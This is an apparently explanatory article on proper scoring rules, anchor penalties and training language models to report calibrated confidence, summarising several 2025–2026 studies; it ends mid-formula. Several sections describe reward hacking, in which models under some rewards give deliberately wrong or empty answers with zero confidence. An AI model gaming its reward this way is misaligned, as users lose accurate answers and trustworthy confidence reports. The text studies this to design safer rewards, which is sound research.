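# Proper scoring rules and confidence elicitation: quadratic and Bernoulli KL anchors on reported probabilities

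## Reported confidence, scoring rules and anchors

Confidence elicitation means getting a forecaster to attach a probability to a claim. The forecaster can be a meteorologist who puts the chance of rain at 70%, or a language model that answers a question and then states how likely its answer is to be right. A system could use these probabilities to pass on high-confidence answers and withhold the rest, provided that answers given with 0.9 confidence are right nine times in ten. Many models' stated probabilities don't match their accuracy in this way, because the models tend to state high confidence in their wrong answers too.

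One remedy is further training, in which a program checks whether each answer is right and a formula turns the stated probability and the outcome into a reward. Proper scoring rules, known to statisticians since the 1950s, are formulas whose average reward is highest when the stated probability equals the true one. Training often also includes an anchor, a term that penalises the model for moving away from its earlier output. With both terms, the stated probability settles somewhere between the true probability and the model's earlier figure. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mostly about a different problem, treats two shapes of anchor on a stated probability in a single proposition. Much of the rest follows from standard results on scoring rules and some calculus.

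### Reports and calibration

The report c is a model's stated probability that its answer is correct. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to write its reasoning, then an answer, then c, all as ordinary text. Che and colleagues instead read c from a small trained component attached to the model's internal state.

The true probability, q, here means the probability that the model's answer is correct given what the model can observe. It is the share of questions the model gets right among all those that look the same to it as this one, so two models facing the same question can have different values of q. Once an answer is written, it is either right or wrong, and in one sense its probability of being right is already 1 or 0. Damani and colleagues raise this point in a footnote and reply that a predictor with limited information or computation can still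 be uncertain.

A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it reports confidence c, a fraction c turn out correct. For a single case, the condition is c = q, where q is the probability that the answer is correct.

| Report | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0 |

This model is calibrated when it reports 0.6 or 0.2 and badly overconfident when it reports 0.9. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error of 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. Damani and colleagues compute this error by sorting reports into ten bins. Before their training, their model answered 39.7% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and its calibration error was 0.53. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, its average report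 was about 0.93.

A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 0.7 on every one is calibrated, but its reports don't help tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this point about rain forecasts, where the most useful probabilities are generally close to 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this concentration sharpness and describe the goal of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. The single-case condition c = q is therefore stronger than calibration in groups, and the scores below reward this stronger condition.

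### Two scores and the cost of misreporting

Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score of one report is (c − y)², the squared difference between report and outcome. Lower is better, so when the Brier score serves as a reward it enters with a minus sign. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened: ln c if the answer is right, ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. It is never above zero, and higher is better. (Sign conventions vary; Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write both scores as penalties.)

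Suppose q = 0.7. A model that reports c receives a Brier penalty of (1 − c)² seven times in ten and c² the other three times, so on average it pays

0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c².

At c = 0.7 that comes to 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. The table gives the same calculation for other reports and for the logarithmic score, whose average is 0.7 ln c + 0.3 ln(1 − c). The "cost" columns show how much worse each report scores than the honest one.

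| Report c | Mean Brier penalty | Cost | Mean log score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.040 | −0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0 | −0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.040 | −0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 0.084 | −1.389 | 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.090 | −∞ | ∞ |

Both scores are best at 0.7. To see that this holds for any q, expand the mean Brier penalty:

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

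The last term depends only on the uncertainty in the question itself, so no choice of c can reduce it. The remaining term, (c − q)², is the penalty for misreporting under the Brier score, and it is zero only at c = q.

For the logarithmic score the same subtraction, honest average minus actual average, gives

KL(q‖c) = q ln(q/c) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − c)).

This is the Bernoulli KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler; "Bernoulli" means the event has only two outcomes. It is zero when its two arguments are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, since KL(0.7‖0.9) is 0.154, as in the table, while KL(0.9‖0.7) is 0.116. The order of the arguments will matter a good deal when anchors also use KL divergences.

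A score is strictly proper if its expected value is highest only when c = q. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a score that equals 1 when the outcome reported as more probable happens, and 0 otherwise. With q = 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 both score 0.7 on average. An honest report of 0.7 does as well as any other, so the score is proper, but it isn't strictly proper because every report above 0.5 has the same average. Using the distance |c − y| as the penalty, instead of its square, gives a score that isn't proper at all. At q = 0.7 the average penalty is 0.7 − 0.4c, so the best report is 1.

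The table also shows that the two scores disagree. Under the Brier score, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad, since each is 0.2 away from q. Under the logarithmic score, 0.5 is clearly better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. This matters for an anchored model, which ends up at an imperfect report by construction, but hardly matters for a model free to reach c = q, because every strictly proper score has the same optimum.

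### From weather forecasts to a general theory

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted to prevent what he called "playing the system", since forecasters could find it easier to exploit a scoring system than to predict the weather. He proposed squared error on stated probabilities to remove the advantage of doing so. In his worked example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19, against 0.42 for stating the observed frequency of rain, 30%, every time. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double those of the one-event score used here.) The statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the general property to John McCarthy, the designer of Lisp, in 1956. In 1971 L. J. Savage connected proper scores to the foundations of subjective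 probability and gave what is now called the Savage representation. He called his version "figurative"; Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous one in a 2005 technical report and the 2007 journal article that most later work cites. Forecasting tournaments now use both the Brier and logarithmic scores, but Damani and colleagues found little use of them in the reinforcement learning of language models when they wrote.

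### The Savage form

Savage's representation puts every strictly proper score for a yes/no event into one formula. Take a strictly convex function Γ on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that bends upwards everywhere. If the report is c and the true probability is q, the expected score is

Γ(c) + Γ′(c)(q − c).

Geometrically, the expected score for reporting c is the height at q of the tangent to the curve Γ at c. Because Γ bends upward, this tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at c. The expected score therefore reaches its maximum, Γ(q), only when c = q. For any other report, the expected score lost is the vertical gap at q between the curve and the tangent.

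For the Brier score as a reward, Γ(c) = −c(1 − c). With q = 0.7 and c = 0.9, the formula gives −0.09 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.25, which matches the table. For the logarithmic score, Γ(c) = c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c), and its derivative Γ′(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)) is called the logit of c. The logit maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. It is 0 at c = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1.

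Training moves a report according to the slope of the expected score, so the slope is what the later calculations need. Differentiating the formula with respect to c, the two terms in Γ′ cancel and leave

slope = Γ″(c)(q − c).

The factor q − c moves the report up when it is too low and down when it is too high, and the factor Γ″(c) scales the strength of that correction. For the Brier score Γ″ is 2 everywhere, and Che and colleagues use this fact to show that a Brier-trained report never gets stuck at the ends of the scale. For the logarithmic score Γ″ is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 101 at c = 0.99. With q = 0.7, a report of 0.99 meets a slope of −0.58 under Brier and about −29 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore preferable for correcting near-certain reports harshly, but it can let a few extreme cases dominate the training.

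### Anchors

An anchor is a penalty on the distance between the trained model's output and that of a reference model, usually the same model before this round of training. It is unrelated to the anchoring effect in psychology. The anchor is meant to limit drift, because a reward measures only part of what people want from a model, and training on the reward alone can make the model worse in other ways. Che and colleagues describe a KL anchor to the base model as standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers commonly use to tune chat models to people's preferences, and give typical anchor weights of 0.001 to 0.05. Developers can also leave the anchor out, as Damani and colleagues did.

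The usual KL anchor compares two probability distributions over what the model might write. A report that the model computes as a plain number, with no sampling, has no such distribution behind it, as Che and colleagues point out, so an anchor on it has to act on the number directly. Write c0 for the reference confidence, the report that the model gave before this training, and β for the anchor weight. The quadratic anchor is the penalty

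(β/2)(c − c0)²,

and the KL anchor is

β·KL(c‖c0).

The quadratic and Bernoulli KL anchors are both zero at c = c0 and grow as c moves away in either direction. The KL anchor takes the trained model's report as its first argument, as is usual for anchors in reinforcement learning, whereas the expected loss from misreporting under the logarithmic score, KL(q‖c), takes the report as its second. Because the order differs, the two expressions behave quite differently near 0 and 1.

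Neither anchor depends on the true probability q, so each pulls the report towards c0 equally strongly whether c0 was a good estimate or a bad one. If the reference model was already calibrated on a question, then c0 = q, and reporting q is optimal under both the anchor and the score. Otherwise, the sum of a strictly proper score and an anchor is not proper, because the report that optimizes it differs from q.

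To find that best report, take the expected score minus the penalty and look for the top of the resulting curve. The top lies where the score's slope equals the anchor's slope. With A(c) for the penalty,

Γ″(c)(q − c) = A′(c).

When c0 is above q, the overconfident case, the optimal report lies strictly between them. At c = c0 the anchor penalty is at its minimum and has zero slope, while the expected score still rises as c falls towards q, so lowering the report slightly improves the objective however large β is. At c = q the expected score has zero slope and the penalty still falls as c rises towards c0, so raising the report slightly improves the objective. For the Brier and logarithmic scores with either of these anchors, the optimum is unique because the expected score is strictly concave in c and the penalty is strictly convex. The optimum approaches q as β shrinks to zero and c0 as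 β grows. Under the Brier score, the quadratic anchor gives a weighted average of q and c0, while the KL anchor gives an equation involving logits.

For the balance point, only the ratio of the score's scale to β matters, so doubling the score has the same effect as halving β. An anchor weight therefore means little unless the scale of the score is known. With Brier's original two-column score, β would have to be twice as large to keep the report in the same place.

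The condition also assumes that training can set the report for each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so correcting one report changes others. Che and colleagues show that when the component producing the report cannot match q everywhere, Brier training without an anchor moves it to the closest fit to q in mean squared error.

### From a report to a decision

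How much a miscalibrated report matters depends on what people do with it. A common use is deciding whether to answer at all. Suppose a system earns +1 for a correct answer, loses λ for a wrong one, and gets 0 for abstaining. Answering is worth on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ,

which is positive exactly when q is above

t = λ/(1 + λ).

Che and colleagues trace this answering threshold to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (λ = 1), the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 4.5/5.5, or 0.818, at λ = 4.5 and to 0.9 at λ = 9. A deployed system has no access to q, so it compares c with t instead. It makes the wrong choice whenever c and q fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An error in c that leaves it on the same side as q does not affect this decision.

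A proper score is a hedge for a designer who doesn't know the decision threshold in advance. Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on a 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish, relate each proper score to a weighted collection of decisions, one for each possible threshold. The weight at threshold t is Γ″(t), the same factor that sets how strongly the score pulls on a report. The Brier score weights all thresholds evenly, whereas the logarithmic score puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

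The running example for comparing the designs is a question with q = 0.3 on which the reference model reports c0 = 0.9. The model is usually wrong on such questions but almost always reports high confidence. A report of 0.9 is worse in expectation than an honest report of 0.3, by 0.36 under the Brier score and by KL(0.3‖0.9), about 1.03, under the logarithmic score. The slope of the expected score at c0 is 2 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −1.2 for Brier and about −6.7 for the logarithmic score. To reach q, the report must move from 2.2 to −0.85 on the logit scale.

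At λ = 4.5, a system that trusts the original report of 0.9 will answer, since 0.9 exceeds 0.818, and will lose 2.85 points per question on average. It would lose no points by abstaining. The system would stop answering such questions if the report fell below 0.818, a much smaller drop than the 0.6 needed for calibration.

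## Training a model on correctness plus a confidence score

The calculations so far kept the answer fixed and varied only the reported confidence. In training, both can change because the same model produces both. A reward meant for the reported confidence can then change which answers the model gives, and under some proper scoring rules a deliberately wrong answer gets the highest reward.

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Each response earns

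y − (c − y)²,

where y is the outcome, as before. A right answer with a report of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same report earns −0.81. With a report of 0.3 the two figures are 0.51 and −0.09.

### Why the best response is both honest and accurate

The obvious worry is an answer that is certain to be wrong. Its true probability is 0, so a report of 0 is perfectly calibrated and costs nothing under the Brier score. To see whether this pays, give the correctness term a weight α, so that the reward is αy − (c − y)². RLCR has α = 1. Averaged over the two outcomes, the reward is

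αq − (c − q)² − q(1 − q).

The report appears only in the middle term, so c = q is best for any answer and any α. An honest model then earns

αq − q(1 − q) = q² + (α − 1)q,

which under RLCR is simply q². This rises all the way from q = 0 to q = 1. If the model could write one answer that is right 60% of the time and another that is right 30% of the time, honest reports would earn 0.36 and 0.09, and no dishonest report could lift either figure. The best response is therefore the answer most likely to be right, together with its true probability. A surely wrong answer with a report of 0 earns 0, the least that an honest model can earn.

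Damani and colleagues prove a more general version. Let S(c, y) be the penalty that a proper score assigns to report c and outcome y, so that an honest model earns

W(q) = αq − qS(q, 1) − (1 − q)S(q, 0).

As q rises, the odds of a right answer improve and the honest report rises too. The change in the report has no first-order effect, because c = q was already the best report. Only the change in the odds counts, and the slope is

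W′(q) = α − [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)].

A better answer never lowers the reward if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ α for every p between 0 and 1. In other words, a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at every reported probability. The last line of the printed proof drops the α and reverses the sign, but the condition stated in the lemma is correct.

For the Brier score the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so α = 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − p)/p). That is 2.2 at p = 0.1 and 4.6 at p = 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite α is large enough. With α = 1 and a report of 0.1, a right answer gets 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30 and a wrong one gets ln 0.9 = −0.11.

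The table gives the average reward of an honest model under five rewards.

| Reward | q = 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone (α = 0) | 0 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier (α = 1, RLCR) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + Brier (α = 2) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
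| Correctness + logarithmic score | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Wherever a figure is negative, a model would earn more reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. In the running example, where q = 0.3, this is the case for three of the five rewards.

### What RLCR achieved without an anchor

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from each question's accompanying text, so that the amount of evidence varied. A separate run used 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The training method sampled 32 responses to each question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. They left out the usual division by the group's standard deviation, a step that can bias the reported confidences,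 and used no KL penalty (β = 0).

The baseline was trained with the correctness reward alone. In the table, "elsewhere" means question sets of other kinds, six for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
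| HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | none (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the kind of question used in training, the calibration term lowered accuracy by less than one point and removed most of the calibration error. The correctness-only model reported a confidence between 0.9 and 1 on nearly every HotpotQA question. Its reports were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, since a randomly chosen right answer had a higher report than a randomly chosen wrong one only half the time. Under RLCR, that figure rose to 69%.

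The model also had to write an analysis of its own uncertainty before giving a number, and some of the gain might have come from that step. To check, Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the correctness-only model, and its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the RLCR model, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. RLCR also improved on correctness-only training for two other models trained on HotpotQA, cutting the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

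These runs show how far reports can land from q without an anchor. The theory predicts c = q, and the result on HotpotQA was close. On unfamiliar kinds of question the error was still 0.21, so a trained report can miss the true probability even without an anchor.

In one variant, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model before the maths training on 500 uncertainty analyses written with the help of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy elsewhere fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%. Damani and colleagues suggest that a small KL penalty would have reduced the damage, but they did not test this.

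### How much weight correctness needs

At a report c, a right answer earns α − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The difference is

α − 1 + 2c.

Che and colleagues derive this expression by differentiating the expected reward with respect to q, holding the report fixed. It measures how strongly the reward encourages accuracy, which depends on the report.

Without a correctness term, the push toward correct answers is 2c − 1, which is negative for every report below 0.5. Che and colleagues add a constant 1 to the Brier reward, so an honest model receives 1 − q + q² on average. This reward is lowest at q = 0.5, so a model below that point raises its reward by answering slightly less accurately and lowering its reported confidence to match. Above that point, a model can still gain from a large enough drop in accuracy. An honest model with q = 0.9 receives 0.91, but it would receive 1 for giving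 a surely wrong answer and reporting 0.

A model can learn to exploit this loophole during training. When Damani and colleagues continued training their correctness-trained model with the Brier reward alone, its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration error was also zero. They note that a KL penalty might soften the collapse, but the reward would still push accuracy down.

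At α = 1 the push is 2c, which is never negative but vanishes as the report approaches 0. On a hard question with q = 0.05 and an honest report, a right answer is worth only 0.1 more than a wrong one under RLCR (α = 1), compared with 1.1 more at α = 2. Che and colleagues consider the case q = c = 0, where the push is α − 1. A model near that corner moves into it if α is below 1 and away from it if α is above 1. At α = 1 the push is zero and the corner is a stationary point, which is why they require α to be strictly greater than 1.

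RLCR sits on this boundary. This is consistent with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best response and holds at α = 1 because q² is strictly increasing. The objection is about how training gets there. The corner is also not much of a trap, since any q above 0 pulls the honest report above 0 and so restores some push towards accuracy. Overconfidence strengthens that push. At a report of 0.9 it is 1.8 under RLCR, compared with 1 under a correctness-only reward, and it fades only as the reports on hard questions come down.

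In practice, RLCR stayed within a point of the correctness-only model on its own question types, which suggests the boundary did little harm there. Che and colleagues trained language models only at α = 2, so their case for a larger weight rests on the derivation, not on a comparison.

When there is an anchor, it also matters how a designer raises the weight on correctness relative to the Brier term. Doubling the correctness bonus gives the same ratio as halving the Brier term, but it doesn't change the anchored report, because the bonus doesn't depend on c. Halving the Brier term has the same effect on the report as doubling β.

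### Where deliberately wrong answers appeared

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested many such rewards side by side. They use the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model that answers wrongly on purpose, or abstains, so that a low report will be accurate. They keep the correctness reward at 1 and put a weight k on the Brier penalty:

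y − k(c − y)².

Dividing the reward by k gives the earlier form with α = 1/k, so their safety condition, k ≤ 1, is equivalent to α ≥ 1. For k > 1, an honest model's expected reward is q − kq(1 − q), which is negative whenever q is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, giving up gives a higher expected reward than answering honestly on every question the model would get right less than half the time. With correctness plus an unweighted logarithmic score, this happens when q is below about 0.648.

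The table shows their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-3B after training with each reward. DeepMath is a set of harder maths problems, and HotpotQA-Modified has some of the source paragraphs removed. The reward in the last row is built by averaging over answering thresholds.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
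| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness + log, k = 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness + log, k = 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Uniform average over thresholds | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

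The two unsafe rewards, Brier with k = 2 and the logarithmic score with k = 1, destroyed accuracy on DeepMath but did little harm on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA-Modified, with k = 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up where q is low. Tan and colleagues also found responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 at the end of training.

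The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.648 don't fully explain when hacking appears. On hard BigMath problems the correctness-only model was right only 32% of the time, well below 0.5, yet the k = 2 reward left accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy was 95% and 75% on the dataset's other two difficulty levels, and the model uses the same weights for all three. This may have kept accuracy on the hard problems from falling, but Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking appears to future work.

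The two groups also disagree about the logarithmic score in practice. Damani and colleagues first tried it on a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The prompt allowed the model to answer −1 with a confidence of 0. When trained on correctness plus the logarithmic score, the model gave that answer almost every time and had an accuracy of zero. The model trained on RLCR's reward made real predictions and was right 34% of the time.

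On HotpotQA, however, Damani and colleagues saw no collapse with the same logarithmic reward. Accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for RLCR, and calibration error was 0.07, against 0.03. They had trained on questions with missing paragraphs, much like those on which the smaller model of Tan and colleagues lost most of its accuracy. The studies used different models and training set-ups, so the reason for the different results is hard to isolate. Damani and colleagues expected hacking to depend on the data and the size of the model. With an unsafe reward, a training run may or may not sample the response that exploits it.

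### Keeping the logarithmic score

A designer can keep the logarithmic score's stronger correction of near-certain errors in two ways. The first is to bound the score. If every report is at least ε, the largest value of S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is ln((1 − ε)/ε), and a finite correctness weight can offset it. Tan and colleagues take ε = 1/203, which requires a ratio of ln 202, or about 5.3, between the correctness reward and the score, so they give the logarithmic term a weight of 1/5.3 ≈ 0.19. In the table above, that reward does as well as correctness alone. It is technically still unsafe for reports below 1/203, so they suggest clipping the reports at both ends.

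The other way is to apply the reward only to the stated confidence, not to the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) trains stated confidence with a clipped logarithmic score. Clipping limits the penalty, so a wrong answer with a report of 1 earns a large negative reward instead of minus infinity. Clipping alone doesn't prevent deliberate mistakes, because the reward has no correctness term and a surely wrong answer with a report near 0 still scores almost perfectly. According to Damani and colleagues, the *Rewarding Doubt* experiments showed that accuracy is preserved if the reward acts only on the part of the response that states the confidence. The answer is then treated as fixed, so q no longer depends on the rewarded text and the model can score better only by moving c towards q.

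Damani and colleagues tested an adapted version of this design. They started from their correctness-trained model and rewarded only the uncertainty analysis and the report, using a Brier score instead of the logarithmic one. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.08, both close to RLCR's 62.1% and 0.03. But the model was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, giving a right answer a higher report than a wrong one 53% of the time, against 69% under RLCR. They suggest that the correctness-trained model may be a poor starting point for further training, or that learning to answer and to judge answers together may help both. The comparison provides little evidence about *Rewarding Doubt* itself, which used a different score and different tasks.

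Applying the reward to the report alone also removes the need to choose α, but it requires a separate stage of training for accuracy. Accuracy can still drift in the second stage, because the report and the answer share weights.

### Rewards built from answering thresholds

Another family of rewards starts from the decision that the report is meant to inform. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty is the λ of the previous section, chosen so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when q is above t.

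With a single threshold t, a model learns only whether its confidence is above or below t. Damani and colleagues saw this when they trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. Its accuracy matched RLCR's, but its calibration error was 0.31 when they later asked it for probabilities.

Two 2026 papers by Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over many thresholds, an approach they call behavioural calibration. The model gives an answer and a report c. The reward then treats the model as having answered at every threshold below c and abstained at every threshold above it. With a weight w(t) on each threshold, Tan and colleagues write the reward for a right answer and for a wrong answer as

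f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

The model in effect answers at some thresholds where it should abstain if c is above q, and abstains at some where it should answer if c is below q. Both mistakes lower the expected reward, so c = q is best. A right answer also never earns less than a wrong one, because at each threshold the reward is positive for a right answer and zero or negative for a wrong one.

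The choice of weight recovers familiar scores:

- With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the integrals are f(c) = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². This is exactly RLCR's reward.
- With w(t) = 1, they are f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c). A right answer earns its own report, and a wrong one meets a logarithmic penalty as c approaches 1.
- With w(t) = 1/t, the first integral is infinite at its lower end. Starting both at a small ε instead gives the logarithmic score plus a correctness bonus of ln((1 − ε)/ε), apart from a constant. The bonus is just the amount that the bounded-score condition demands.

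Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward of the kind they consider, meaning one that favours honest reports and never penalises better answers, can be built this way, as an average over thresholds plus, possibly, a fixed bonus for a correct answer. For a Brier term of weight 1, the bonus is α − 1, so it is 0 for RLCR and 1 when α = 2.

The extra reward for correctness may matter more than the safety proof suggests. With the uniform weight, a right answer scores −ln(1 − c) more than a wrong one at reported confidence c. When c is low, this difference is about c, half the incentive for accuracy under RLCR. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, this reward was safe in theory and did reasonably well on three datasets, but on DeepMath it reached only 29.2% on hard problems and 33.1% on easy ones, against 41.9% and 53.1% for correctness alone. Two related rewards, with incentives between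 those of the uniform reward and RLCR, lost much less. A weak incentive on hard questions would explain the pattern, but so might an unstable training run, and the drop appears on only one dataset. Adding a fixed term for correctness to the uniform reward would directly test the argument for α > 1.

The weights also determine whether the score penalizes overconfidence or underconfidence more. The Brier score penalizes errors of the same size equally in either direction. The uniform weight penalizes overconfidence more, and other weights penalize underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues ordered eight safe rewards from most lenient to most severe on overconfidence and trained three small models on them. The average gap between confidence and accuracy followed this order in most cases. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses were badly formatted. All these rewards have an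 optimum at c = q, though it may not be the only one, so the differences come from training that stops short of the optimum. An anchored report also stops short of the optimum, and the shape of the score will affect by how much.

### Training a separate report at α = 2

Che and colleagues tested the combination of correctness and Brier score on reports from their trained linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations on the prompt. They required an answer to every question because a model that chooses between answering and abstaining during training can end up refusing everything.

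The reward was 2y + 1 − (y − c)². It trained the answers by reinforcing the better responses in each group, while the probe learned directly from the gradient of the Brier score. The training questions were chosen so that the model was right between 15% and 35% of the time on 80% of them, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. A KL anchor covered only the text of the answers, so these runs don't test where an anchored report settles. Che and colleagues study that by proof and simulation.

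| Run | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, start | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, end (three seeds) | 0.78–0.81 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, end (one seed) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

Coverage is the share of questions whose reported probability exceeds the answering threshold of 0.818. The smaller model answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, but its coverage started at 0.47, so the untrained probe would have withheld more than half of its answers. The 7B model's coverage started at 0.42 and passed 0.8 within 631 of its 8,000 training steps.

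All three measures improved together, which is good evidence that this reward doesn't lead to deliberate mistakes, but weaker evidence of calibration. The Brier score includes the term q(1 − q), which shrinks as accuracy approaches 1, so the score can improve even if the reports get no more informative. A model with 69% accuracy that reported 0.69 every time would have a Brier score of 0.21, and one with 94% accuracy that always reported 0.94 would score 0.06. Both scores are close to the final figures in the table, so if accuracy and Brier score cover the same questions, most of the improvement could have come from better answers. In a shorter run of the smaller model with a different optimiser, accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.57 while the Brier score stayed near 0.27.

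Che and colleagues say that the probe, not the reward, limited the smaller model's result, and that the runs show the direction of change more than the quality of the final decisions. They did not test confidence stated in words, which is the kind RLCR trains.

### A flat region in the score

Reports below the answering threshold all lead to abstention, so a designer might see no reason to keep correcting them. In a simulation, Che and colleagues kept an anchor in place but replaced the Brier score with a constant for every report below the threshold. This left the rule proper but no longer strictly proper.

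For a question with q = 0.3, a reference confidence of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.75, the score pulls the report down from 0.9 until it reaches 0.75, where the pull vanishes. The anchor still pulls upwards, so a report that falls below the threshold soon returns to it. In the simulation, the learned confidence ended at 0.7499 with a moderate anchor. With a strong anchor, it settled above the threshold, and the system answered questions on which it should have abstained. The clipped rule did no better than the ordinary Brier score at any anchor weight tested, and sometimes did worse.

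Che and colleagues conclude that a region with no training signal matters more than whether the rule is proper. The same concern applies to clipping a logarithmic score near 1. If every report above 0.995 receives the same reward, the score does not correct a computed report that starts at 0.999, even when the answer is usually wrong. A model that samples its confidence as text can still learn to lower it, because it occasionally states a lower number and receives a higher reward. The correctness-only model of Damani and colleagues would start in or near such a region, because its average report is close to 1.

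## A KL anchor on the decision to answer or abstain

Che and colleagues found a problem worse than a clipped score in a more common design, where the model chooses during training whether to answer or abstain. As the model stops answering, the reward and the KL anchor both lose their effect on that choice, so they replaced the choice with a reported confidence and anchored the report instead.

Write a for the probability that the model answers a question and v for the logit of a. Then a = σ(v), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) reverses the logit. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0, so answering earns on average

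m = (1 + λ)q − λ,

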